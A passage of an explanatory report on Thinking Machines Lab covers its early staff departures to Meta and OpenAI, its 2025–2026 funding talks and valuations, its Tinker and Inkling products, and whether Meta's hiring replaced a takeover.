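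The large offers and the cliff together best explain why early employees left in the spring of 2026. Meta and OpenAI could already pay such sums in July 2025, when everyone refused, but leaving then meant giving up every share. Axios' *AI startup founders are in flux* (2026) suggests that investors should demand stricter terms to keep founders, and Business Insider reports that some pay specialists want the first shares to vest after five years. A startup that tried this alone would struggle to hire, because its competitors would still offer shares after one year or sooner. Thinking Machines Lab took a milder step in March, when it advertised for someone to redesign how it distributes shares.

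### The $50 billion funding talks

The January departures came while Murati was trying to raise money. In November 2025 the startup was seeking up to $5 billion at a valuation of at least $50 billion, according to The Decoder's *Thinking Machines Lab reportedly seeks up to 5 billion dollars*, which summarises a report in The Information. After Zoph left, The Decoder relayed another report that investors had grown uneasy. The talks ended without a deal.

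Apart from the departures, investors had an obvious reason to hesitate over the price. Murati was asking for about five times the July valuation, and the startup had released only one product since then, Tinker. Kahn and Goldman's source, who was outside both companies, speculated that Simo had seen a chance to damage the startup's fundraising by hiring its best-known people.

New funding talks began in September 2026. The Information first reported that the startup wanted at least $1 billion at a valuation of $40 billion or more before the investment, then revised the amount to between $5 billion and $6 billion. Dina (2026) pointed out in *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* that most other outlets kept repeating the smaller number. PYMNTS still uses it in the headline *Thinking Machines Lab Seeks $1 Billion at $40 Billion Valuation*.

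Dina also traced the revised figures to Andreessen Horowitz, which had led the 2025 round and had told its own investors about the talks. A venture firm has good reason to be accurate with its investors, though it also likes to show them that its holdings are rising in value. Accel was to lead the new round, and Nvidia was to provide about half the money.

The deal was close to completion by November 9, according to Realiteti's *Mira Murati drejt një tjetër suksesi* (2026), an Albanian-language summary of a Business Insider story. The terms were a $5 billion investment at a valuation of $40 billion before the investment, or $45 billion after it. There appears to be no public confirmation that the round has closed.

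If the deal closes on those terms, the price will be lower than Murati wanted a year earlier. The reduction is 11% if the $50 billion she wanted included the new money, which would have valued the company itself at $45 billion, and 20% if it didn't. It is not clear which is correct. Either way, investors were prepared to pay four times the July 2025 price for a company that four of its six co-founders had left. The engineer's 0.2% stake would have grown from $24 million to $80 million, ignoring any shares issued in the meantime.

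### Products and computing power in late 2026

The startup had much more to show investors by then. In May 2026 it announced a model that converses in real time, handles interruptions and translates as people speak. Murati previewed these "interaction models" in June, in her first public appearance in 18 months, according to *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product* (Dina, 2026).

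Fortune's *Murati's Thinking Machines releases first AI model for broad use* (2026) covered the July launch of Inkling, a language model with 975 billion weights that anyone can download. *Thinking Machines Inkling* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company admitted Inkling was not the best model available and presented it as a base for businesses to adapt. This approach makes commercial sense alongside Tinker, which until then had helped customers fine-tune other companies' models.

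A second model, Inkling 2 Small, followed on November 5. The few technical details come from DoNews' *Thinking Machines Lab以400亿美元估值融资50亿美元*, an automatically generated brief, so they should be treated with some caution. It lists 594 billion weights, of which 17 billion are active at a time. In this design, called a mixture of experts, the model selects a small part of its weights to process each piece of text. Because it uses only about 3% of them at a time, it needs far less computation than its full size would suggest.

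PYMNTS, again citing The Information, reports that Thinking Machines Lab's annualised revenue, or what it would earn in a year at its current rate, is at least a few hundred million dollars. At $300 million, a $40 billion valuation would be about 133 times revenue. Meta's deal for Scale AI valued that company at no more than about 15 times its expected revenue. Investors in Thinking Machines Lab are paying mostly for what its researchers might do next, as they were in 2025.

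In April 2026 the company also signed a cloud contract with Google, worth several billion dollars, that gives it access to Nvidia's GB300 chips. The contract is at least as large as the company's 2025 funding round, so it will probably need the new investment to pay for it. Some of Nvidia's money would then return to Nvidia through Google's chip purchases.

### Whether Meta hired what it could not buy

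Zuckerberg tried to buy Thinking Machines Lab in 2025, but Murati refused to sell. A year later, seven members of its founding team had gone to Meta. Zuckerberg had hired some of the people he wanted, including Andrew Tulloch, whom he wanted most, but he had not acquired the equivalent of the company.

Seven people are a sixth of the founding team. Metz's arrival in August brought Meta's total to eight, and Tulloch's departure reduced it to seven again, if none of the others has moved. Meta did not get Murati, Schulman, the software behind Tinker, or a group of 50 people used to working together. The startup remained a competitor and went on to release its own models and hire some of Meta's senior researchers.

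Meta may have paid about as much for each person it hired as it would have paid in a takeover. In July 2025 investors valued Thinking Machines Lab, excluding its cash, at about $200 million per employee, and some of the offers to founding members were in the same range. Hiring let Meta choose whom it wanted and spread the payments over years, with the right to stop paying anyone who left. But Meta gave up the non-compete promises it could have asked of the founders in a takeover, and it could not prevent Tulloch from leaving for Anthropic, as he reportedly did after eleven months.

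Meta was also responsible for only part of the startup's losses. Of the 13 people who left early on, seven went to Meta and six to OpenAI or xAI, and three of the four co-founders who left went first to OpenAI. Some of the seven who joined Meta might have left once their shares vested, even without an offer from Zuckerberg. Meta's indirect influence was probably larger, because its 2025 offers had raised researchers' pay across the industry, including what OpenAI had to pay to win back its former staff.
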